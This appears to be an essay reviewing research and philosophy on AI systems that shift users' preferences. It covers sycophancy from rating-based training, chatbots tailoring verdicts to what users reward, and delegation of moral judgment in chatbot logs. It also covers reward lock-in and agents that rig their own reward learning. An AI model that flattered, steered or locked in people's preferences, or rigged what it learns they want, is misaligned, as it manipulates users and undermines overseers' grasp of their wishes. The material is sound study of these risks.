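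The models became more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault, and they distinguished between the two groups at least as well as before. Asking for honesty barely reduced this increase. The rate at which the model sided with at-fault posters rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who did not.

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model did learn to tailor its verdicts to that goal. It sided with reassurance seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided less often than before with at-fault users who had other goals. A chatbot may therefore compromise between users' wishes when it can't tell users apart, but it gives each user the answer that user rewards when it can. The model's verdicts followed the facts no better than before training,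 whether or not users' goals were stated.

This is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, because the researchers varied only the mixture of users. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present when another model rated the conversations without knowing the users' goals. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in five of six usable published models that other developers had trained for empathy, although those models differed from their originals in several ways. However, the experiments did not measure anyone's preferences. A person whom the model wrongly reassures might come to care less about treating others fairly, or might care just as much but be mistaken about what happened.

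### Training on real people's ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied real people instead of simulated users. For an earlier project, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot replies in 2023. The researchers trained a small Llama model on those ratings in two ways, once on everyone's ratings together and once with an adjustment for each individual. Of the original participants, 530 returned in 2025 and talked to both trained models, the untrained model, and a model whose instructions included a description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

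Participants preferred the two trained models. An AI grader scored these models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale and 0.63 points higher for "relationship-seeking", which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences. Both traits were associated with higher ratings. With length and the other measured traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy predicted a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. An extra point for specific, tailored content predicted a rating 4.88 points higher, so people were not rewarding sycophancy alone. These results support part of what the simulations suggest, which is that real people's ratings tend to reward sycophancy and that training on those ratings increases it.

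The same project has some evidence about whether preferences changed. In 2023, participants wrote short statements of how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The only type of preference that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

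This is evidence against a rapid change in what people want from chatbots. But the participants saw their old statements before answering, which may have encouraged them to agree with them, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't used AI. The statements also covered only how AI should behave, so someone could give the same answer in both years despite having changed their mind about religion or their career.

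Kirk and colleagues also tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the participant's own four conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulations were much better at predicting the models' overall popularity, and sycophancy influenced simulated and real choices to about the same degree.

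This suggests that simulated users in the training experiments can indicate which behaviours people reward on average but predict a particular person's response poorly. That is a bigger problem for Williams and colleagues' finding about targeting than for the general finding about sycophancy. The training experiments simulated users with models other than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's accuracy is only a rough guide to how accurate those models were.

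### Choosing AI for emotional support

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one later. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers randomly assigned them, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive.

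Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. In the analysis, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person.

Because the assignment was random, the conversations probably caused most of this difference, and those with a stranger seem to have changed people's choices more than those with an AI. Based on the numbers in each group, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had chosen AI beforehand, as had 62% of those assigned to a stranger. The share choosing AI then rose by only about 2 points after a conversation with an AI and fell by about 17 points after a conversation with a stranger. This comparison is rough, since the wording of the question changed slightly and no group skipped the conversation.

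The change in choice may also reflect learning. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Someone who wants a supportive listener and finds that a chatbot is better at this than they thought may still want the same thing as before. The experiments also provide no evidence about the incentive to steer, since nobody trained either model on these choices and the AI was following an instruction to be empathetic.

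A longer study with OpenAI addressed the possibility that the effect would fade as soon as the experiment ended. For 28 days, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a person.

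| Assigned topic | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a person, first day | Chose a person, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Among all 981 people analyzed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Interest in AI rose significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. For the decline in choosing a person, only the personal group differed significantly from the non-personal group.

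This is the clearest evidence here that a way of using AI can change people's stated preferences over several weeks. Random assignment makes it likely that the topic mattered, although the groups differed somewhat at the start and the researchers had to adjust for this. But every group used ChatGPT, so the study has no inaction baseline and can't measure influence in the DR-MDP's sense. The 981 people were also the most persistent of the 2,539 who enrolled, and those who dropped out may have responded differently. The study recorded whom people said they would choose, so it can't show whether they later confided less in their friends.

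Shi and colleagues also found that the more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. One standard deviation more validation was associated with about twice the odds of choosing AI, after adjustment for the person's initial preference. The researchers didn't control how much validation each person received, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate. Validation is similar to the behaviour that earned higher ratings in *PRISM-X*, so a developer who trained a chatbot on user ratings might unintentionally shift people towards AI support. This inference combines two studies with different participants and measures, and neither tested the whole sequence from training on ratings to changed preferences.

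### Value judgments in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They call a person's value judgment distorted if it is not true to that person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing wants. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user lets the AI make moral judgments for them.

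In moderate cases, the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong, and in severe cases the user does so systematically. Some users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong in an argument or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI called the partner toxic or told the user to leave, without helping users work out what they wanted from the relationship.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations contained a severe case of this kind. The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over important actions to the AI, such as writing a message to end a relationship. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

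They then searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. This last result is hard to interpret, because users who have adopted the AI's values may see nothing to regret, and any who do regret it may never return to the conversation to say so.

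Delegating a judgment is also different from having a preference changed. Alice could ask a chatbot whether she had treated her sister badly and then ignore the answer. Alternatively, conversations in which she never asked for a moral verdict could gradually make her care less about her sister. The first case would count towards Sharma and colleagues' measure if she asked often enough, but the second might not.

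They used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That standard is lenient, because a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement even though the error would add a conversation to the "moderate or severe" total. Before this step, a smaller model screened the conversations and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to classification errors. If one conversation in 2,000 is severe and the classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest, about half of the flagged conversations are mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

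In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted. It was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false. The ratings applied to whole conversations, though, and can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more cautious answer.

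High ratings would lead a chatbot to encourage delegation only if training rewarded the highly rated replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this preference model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor reliably discouraged it.

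Conversation logs also can't show what the same people would have thought without the AI. Someone who lets a chatbot judge their marriage might otherwise have let a friend or an astrologer do it. Experiments can provide the missing comparison, and Sharma and colleagues cite several. Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed in their texts. These experiments are better evidence than logs that AI can affect what people intend or express, but they don't show that a system learned to have those effects because it was rewarded for them.

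### Recommender systems

Recommender systems come closer to meeting both conditions, since companies train them on real people's behaviour and reward them for engagement. Some of the evidence that they steer preferences still comes from simulations, including Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study. Kanwal and Tran give the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. That surely happens, but the listener may have discovered a taste they already had, as in Russell's durian example.

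A large field experiment found that social media feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in reverse chronological order, while other participants kept the usual algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm increased engagement. But the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

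This null result is evidence against the idea that engagement-based feeds quickly reshape people's politics. It doesn't rule out slower effects, because the participants had used algorithmic feeds for years, and three months without one may not undo the feeds' influence. Their friends also kept seeing algorithmic feeds, which could still affect what the friends posted. Political loyalties may also be harder to change than tastes in music or food.

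The ranking of posts in a social media feed can change how people feel about the opposing political party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. The researchers chose the ranking, so the experiment does not show that a recommender would learn to change people's attitudes because doing so increased engagement.

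## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

A change in someone's preferences may be good by their old preferences and bad by their new ones, or the reverse, so evidence that an AI system caused the change doesn't show whether it was good for them. A designer has to decide which preferences the assistant should serve. Real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences held at that step, favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The designer could instead use the preferences he has at the start, those he has at the end, one set chosen as correct, or a weighted sum of them all.

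### Preferences at the start

Initial reward judges every step by the preferences the person has when the interaction begins:

U(ξ) = Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This seems to remove the reason for steering people. The system can't raise its score by making Bob easier to please, because his later ratings don't count toward it. The objective works well if Bob starts out natural. Each video then lowers the score by 100 and each step without one adds 10, so the system never shows him any.

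Suppose, though, that Bob is already influenced when the designers collect his ratings. By those ratings, showing him videos for all ten steps earns 1,000, and leaving him alone earns −1,000. Without the videos he would return to his natural state after one step, so the system is keeping him at a reward function he would otherwise leave. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If a chance event returned Bob to his natural state, the system would show him another video to convert him back, even though in that state he would rate the video at −100. Collecting new ratings every month might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more videos.

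Designers could produce this objective without meaning to. A common plan for aligning AI systems is to learn what a person wants and then train the system to maximize it over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

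Lock-in can also mean stopping people from trying things. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make soup together in a cooking game. The person wants a high score and also enjoys delivering finished soups, but doesn't yet enjoy putting onions in pots. Doing a task makes the person like it more, and after adding a single onion they would like both tasks equally. They would then spend more time on onions, which their original preferences value less. A robot serving those original preferences would block the person from adding the first onion, even when adding it would help the score.

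Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also push them away from the preferences it serves. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues adapt this into the story of Derek, who most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

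The best policy according to Derek's initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. This changes his preferences, and he rates every later step at −10. The policy would be the same if he rated each one at −10,000, because initial reward doesn't include his later ratings. Maximizing real-time reward would mean leaving Derek alone, so real-time reward does better than initial reward in his case and worse in natural Bob's.

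The assistant keeps Derek writing for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Its defense could be that Derek accepted the risk of unhappiness. People do make such sacrifices, and a miserable poet may not regret it if he still loves poetry, but Derek has lost the ambition as well as the happiness.

### Looking back from the end

Final reward uses the preferences the person has when the interaction is over:

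U(ξ) = Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The case for relying on a person's later preferences is that people usually learn from experience, so they can best judge a course of action when they look back on it. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar standard that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges", attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under that standard, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off.

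The problem is that the system can choose which preferences Bob will have when he looks back. After a single video, he rates the step at 100 if he was influenced and at 10 if he was left alone. Over n steps, the totals are 100n and 10n. Influencing him therefore gives the higher total from the first step, rather than from the third as under real-time reward, because his earlier objection isn't counted.

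The result is stranger in Derek's case. The optimal policy pushes him into poetry at every step but the last. He then returns to his old life and his old ambition and, looking back, is delighted to have been a poet. The policy's evaluation doesn't count how much he hated it at the time.

Hindsight can mislead even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who is deciding whether to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. She can predict that she would be glad to have conceived now, but this still seems a poor reason to do it.

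In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book bad and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. Although she would regret either choice, maximizing her final reward would still select one, but only by comparing how strongly she would feel about it with the raised standards and with her current ones.

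Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their replies. Raters usually compare finished replies. If each word counts as a step, raters judge the whole reply by the opinion they have formed by the end. The model can then gain from anything that improves that opinion, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out information.

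The comparison holds only loosely. It assumes that a reply changes the rater's preferences as they read it and that every rater starts each reply in the same frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks myopic, because it rewards only the next reply. The rater is often not the user, in which case the model is rewarded for influencing someone it will never talk to. A closer match would be a chatbot trained on ratings that users give at the end of a whole conversation. The comparison helps explain why RLHF can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't show that RLHF rewards lasting changes to what users want.

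### One privileged set of preferences

A designer who thinks that natural Bob is simply the better judge could use his ratings throughout. In general, privileged reward picks one reward parameter, θ\*, and scores every step by it:

U(ξ) = Σₜ R_θ\*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If θ\* is set to natural Bob's ratings, the system leaves Bob alone even if he starts out influenced, which using his initial reward can't achieve. The person never has to hold θ\*, so it could also represent an idealized version of Bob, though it may not be possible to find out what that version would want.

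Choosing the right θ\* doesn't guarantee that the person will keep it. If a designer decides that Derek's ambition is his true preference, the assistant will make him a poet, and he will then lose the ambition. This can happen because the objective rewards outcomes that θ\* rates highly, and the person may have to lose θ\* to reach them.

Pettigrew gives a more general reason to doubt that one self should decide for all the others. Someone who chooses for a group can rely on their own beliefs if they have considered everyone's evidence, because everyone in the group wants those beliefs to be true. But if they rely on their own tastes, the other members can complain. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of a person's past and future selves.

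Bob's case mixes the two. If influenced Bob loves the videos because he believes them, correcting his beliefs wouldn't disrespect his values. But if he would still want them after learning that they were false, favoring natural Bob would mean choosing one set of values over another.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal came out of years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that being a parent might change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and takes a weighted average of how much each of them values an outcome. If Uᵢ(o) is the value that the self at time i gives to outcome o, then

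U(o) = Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(o)

where the weights αᵢ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then maximizes the expected value of U, using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate that job at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If her past selves get no weight, her present self gets a weight of α and her future self gets 1 − α, then the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

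The result depends heavily on Aneri's later rating of 10 for police work. When Pettigrew first describes her, he supposes that police work would suit her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If her later rating were 5.5, she should join the police only if α were below 0.2.

The simplest way to apply this idea to Bob is to give each of his two reward functions a fixed weight, w for natural Bob and 1 − w for influenced Bob, whichever of them he actually holds. The value of each step is then

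a video: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

no video: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Showing videos constantly is better whenever natural Bob's weight, w, is below 200/310, or about 0.65, however long the interaction lasts. With equal weights, a video is worth 0 and leaving Bob alone is worth −45, so weighting the two Bobs equally turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The threshold is above one half because influenced Bob cares more about the difference between the two actions.

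Pettigrew's rule judges an outcome only by the selves who exist in it, so it avoids the seemingly odd result that influenced Bob can outvote natural Bob before influenced Bob exists. If the system never shows a video, every self is natural and the total over n steps is 10n. If it always shows one, the first self is natural and rates the whole course at −100n, while the later selves rate it at 100n. With a weight of α on the first self and the rest on the later selves, always showing a video scores higher if α is below 0.45.

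This doesn't make Bob safe. If each of the n selves has the same weight, the first has only 1/n of the weight, and constant influence is worth 100n − 200, the same as under real-time reward. It again beats inaction from three steps onwards. Protecting Bob in a long interaction would require giving his first self far more weight than any later one.

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how people should set the weights. Carroll and colleagues think his approach is a significant step forward, but they object that someone who resets the weights at each decision may make plans that they later abandon. They also question whether weights can be kept separate from ratings. When natural Bob rates a video at −100, he has presumably already considered that he might one day enjoy it, so also giving weight to influenced Bob's rating may count that possible enjoyment twice.

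Pettigrew also accepts that his rule can give different advice depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. His solution is to describe everything that any past, present or possible future self would care about. This is hard to do for one person's career decision, and much harder for an assistant that may affect every part of someone's life.

### A common scale

All these sums assume that 100 from influenced Bob means the same as 100 from natural Bob. We can measure a single self's ratings using gambles. The worst outcome is assigned a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. If that self is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so this method can't show whether two selves use the same units.

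The units matter a great deal. If influenced Bob's numbers were ten times as large, natural Bob would need about 95% of the weight to be left alone. If they were a tenth as large, he would need only about 15%.

Under Pettigrew's rule, the best action can depend on where the zero point of a self's ratings is set. If we subtract 100 from all of influenced Bob's ratings, he rates a video 0 and no video −200, so his preference for videos is as strong as before. With fixed weights, the subtraction doesn't change which action is better, because it lowers the value of both equally. But if only existing selves count, it lowers the value of influencing Bob and not the value of inaction, so constant influence loses whatever the weights.

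Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. One, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each self in turn and ask which position one would rather be in. This requires people to understand their future selves well, which may be hardest when the change is large. Another is to set every self's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. This would lower natural Bob's threshold under fixed weights from 0.65 to 0.5. Pettigrew objects that people could then make an ice cream more valuable just by imagining a worse outcome than any they had thought of before.

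A third approach is to look for things whose value hasn't changed. Aneri may like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she ever did, but she imagines an evening with ice cream as part of a life in a particular job, and she now values that life differently. At most, the difference in value between the two flavours has stayed the same, which would give her earlier and later values a common unit but not a common zero point. Pettigrew thinks a closely related method can solve the problem, but a designer would still have to apply it to ratings that a machine had learned from clicks and conversations.

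Weights also don't stop the selves from exaggerating their ratings to outvote each other. Even if natural Bob has 80% of the weight, which would protect him if neither Bob exaggerated, influenced Bob can win by multiplying his ratings by a little over 2.2. Natural Bob can then inflate his own ratings in response. Limiting everyone to a scale from −100 to 100 would stop the escalation, but both Bobs would then give only the most extreme ratings. The assistant would learn which action each one preferred, but not how much they cared.

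### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be made rationally in the usual way at all. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) states the usual rule. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ_S p(S) U(AS)

where p(S) is the probability of each state of the world S and U(AS) is the value to the person of doing A in that state. Choosing an act with less than the highest value is irrational. Paul's objection is that someone who has never had a child can't know what value to put in for being a parent. The experience would also change what they care about, so even a correct prediction of how much they would like it would be a prediction about someone with different values.

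Russell's durian has only the first of these features, since a bite wouldn't change his tastes. An assistant could help with such cases by learning from people who have already had the experience. With data from thousands of new parents, it might predict the ratings Alice would give as a parent better than she could, but it would still need a way to weigh those ratings against her present ones.

Paul concludes that there is no rational basis for such choices, while Pettigrew thinks his weighted average supplies one. The dispute matters most to a designer when the assistant could sway the choice. If Alice can't compare the two lives herself, a small push from the assistant might determine which one she lives, and she might be content afterwards in either case.

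### The case for the present self

Because selves are hard to compare, an assistant might simply serve whatever preferences the person has now. At each step it would use the person's present ratings to plan the rest of the interaction, and it would plan again whenever those ratings changed. This differs from initial reward, which never updates the ratings, and from real-time reward, which includes the ratings of future selves in the plan. The table shows what each objective favours when the interaction is long enough for influence to be worthwhile.

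| Objective | Bob, starting natural | Bob, starting influenced | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Show videos | Show videos | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Show videos | Make him a poet |
| Final reward | Show videos | Show videos | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Privileged reward (natural Bob, ambitious Derek) | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
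| Present preferences, updated at each step | Leave him alone | Show videos | Push him into poetry, then stop |

Serving present preferences protects natural Bob. If influenced Bob somehow became natural again, the system would also stop showing him videos. Derek fares better too, since the assistant stops pushing him once he finds that he hates being a poet. If he then went back to his old ambition, though, the assistant would start again.

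Parfit's discussion of past desires supports this approach. Some desires, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises, are meant to count only while the person still has them. Parfit's desire to be a poet was different, because he had wanted to be one even if he later lost interest. He did lose interest, though he didn't come to think that poetry mattered any less, and most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. He also imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and then ceasing to care about it. If all the desires of a lifetime counted equally, he might have to keep paying into the Venice fund.

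If past desires can be ignored because the person no longer has them, it is hard to see why future desires, which the person doesn't have yet, should count in full. Parfit thinks this is clearest for desires that rest on values. A young man who loves risk and spontaneity may expect to care about status and security in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. The reply that people grow wiser doesn't help, because someone who really expects their later opinion to be better has in effect adopted it already.

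Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The argument about the future also has awkward results. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a terrifying theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it by the time he takes it. An assistant that served only his present tastes would still pay for it.

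Parfit is also asking what is rational for a person to do, and an assistant is in a different position. Bob can't avoid acting on what he now believes, but his assistant can take account of what he believes at different times without sharing any of those beliefs. A person's present preferences may also be the product of someone else's influence. An app that served present preferences wouldn't convert natural Bob, but it would keep showing him videos if another app had already converted him.

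Respect for people's autonomy is probably the most common reason for deferring to the present self, since it is their life and overruling them is paternalistic. But Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that theories of autonomy have hardly considered what happens when people's values change. It is also unclear what respecting autonomy requires when someone wants to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang takes everything seriously and wishes he valued frivolity a little more, which he expects would happen if he spent more time with his friend Gail. An assistant that encouraged him to see Gail would be changing his preferences at his own request.

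### Asking to be held to a decision

In her first message, Alice asked the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, so she was trying to bind her future selves. When she later asks for fast food, an assistant that optimizes her initial reward would refuse, while one that serves her present preferences would place the order.

Most people think that someone who has received a promise can always release the person who made it, whatever the promise says. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. By the same reasoning, Alice can withdraw her first message, whatever it says.

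An exception applies when something clouds the person's judgment. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, his begging doesn't release the friend. Parfit's other examples are extreme stress, pain, and the temptation that Ulysses faced. Much of the economic work on self-control, such as Thomas Schelling's, deals with cases like smoking. As Carroll and colleagues note, it is usually clear in those cases which of the person's wishes should count. Alice's case may be one of them if she is simply ravenous.

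Refusing someone who is thinking clearly is harder to justify. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years and wants the peasants to have the land. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard him as a different person if he ever asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that his request doesn't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married, and the man now asking has replaced him.

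An assistant would need to be very careful in reasoning like this. Parfit warns that people can speak insincerely of their past selves, like a bank robber who blames this morning's robbery on a past self. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard also resists dividing a person into successive selves. In her view, people have to see themselves as unified in order to deliberate and act at all, and their unity doesn't depend on any deep metaphysical fact. On this view, Alice's two messages are one agent's decision and her reconsideration of it, which makes it harder to say that the second comes from someone with no right to change the first.

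Pettigrew's Fernando is closer to an ordinary user. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and the decision is irreversible. He now wants to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. His judgment will not be impaired then, and caring about his children is hardly a corruption of his ideals. If he asked an assistant to hold him to the gift and later objected, he would have a reasonable case both times.

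With Alice, the assistant could at least find out what she meant her first message to cover. If she was worried about cravings and this is a craving, refusing is the help she asked for. If her doctor has since told her that the alarming test result was a mistake, she is responding to something she hadn't foreseen. When she first gives the instruction, the assistant could ask her what should count as withdrawing it, such as a request made after a meal and repeated the next day. A passing craving would then rarely undo her decision, and she could still change her mind with a day's delay. If the assistant treated her first message as permanent, it would have to keep refusing her however good her reasons became, and she could not correct it.

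## Designs that remove or limit the incentive to steer

Suppose Alice's assistant will drop her diet if she asks for fast food after a meal and asks again the next day. If she would be easier to satisfy without the diet, the assistant can gain by getting her to ask both times. Choosing whose preferences count therefore doesn't stop the assistant from shaping them. Researchers have proposed several designs that reduce or remove what an assistant gains by changing people. Most make the assistant evaluate its actions as though it couldn't affect what people want.

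### Learning a reward without rigging it

An assistant that learns what someone wants while already acting on it may be able to affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, treat learning as a rule that takes the complete history h of an interaction and returns a probability P(R | h) for each candidate reward function R. The assistant tries to score well under whichever reward function it ends up learning, so it can gain by learning one that is easy to satisfy. They define two properties that restrict this:

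- A learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the assistant expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever it does. In symbols, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R is the same for every policy π, and this stays true at every later point in the interaction.
- A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the assistant can't change, so that learning consists of finding out those facts. If μ is the environment, then P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

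Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an assistant can still influence some unriggable processes. For example, a household robot stands in a hallway with enough power for one job. It can cook pizzas one step to the north, for a reward of 1 if cooking is the right job, or wash a muddy floor one step to the south, for a reward of 0.5 if washing is the right job. The wrong job earns nothing, and each step reduces the reward by 0.05. At the start, the two jobs are equally likely to be the right one.

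Suppose first that a lever two steps to the east makes cooking the right job, and a lever one step to the west makes washing the right job. If the robot goes straight to the pizzas, it expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45. If it pulls the cooking lever first, it takes five steps and earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so it pulls the lever. The process is riggable because the robot chooses what it "learns". The robot cooks in both cases, but the detour adds four steps, which leaves it 0.2 worse off whether the reward is for cooking or for washing. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce a loss of this kind if someone relabels its reward functions in the right way.

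In a variant of this example, the levers are replaced by the robot's owner, who stands two steps to the east and knows which job needs doing. Asking first earns 0.75 if the owner wants cooking and 0.25 if the owner wants washing. The average is 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 for cooking without asking, so the robot asks. The robot cannot change the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.

In the final version of the example, a baby one step to the west answers at random, and the robot accepts the first answer it gets. Both answers are equally likely no matter whom it asks, so the process is still unriggable. But the baby is closer, and the robot expects to earn 0.6 by asking the baby. Judged by what the owner wants, this plan is worth only 0.225, which is less than cooking without asking anyone. The process is influenceable because when the baby and the owner disagree, the robot's choice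 of whom to ask determines what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues ran similar experiments with an agent that could ask either of two parents whether it should become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the two careers and went straight for the money, which it valued at 4.9 but which scored −0.1 by the parents' standard.

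In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. This process is also unriggable, because White and Black remain equally likely to be the rewarded colour. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

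One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can gain by writing one itself. If it is told to maximize the function someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, works out which histories that policy would produce in each possible environment, and uses the reward functions the agent would have learned from those histories. If the default is never to show Bob a video, the app would learn natural Bob's ratings.

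Learning in CIRL is uninfluenceable because the game draws θ before anyone acts. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. They show that, under certain assumptions, the assistant's only reason to affect the person's behaviour is to make it more informative about θ. This usually means asking useful questions, but they note that it could also mean forceful interrogation. The protection depends on θ being fixed. If θ can change, "what Bob will want at the end" is a riggable target, unlike "what Bob would have wanted without the app". An assistant that wrongly assumed a fixed θ could also change Bob by accident and then treat his new behaviour as evidence of what he had always wanted.

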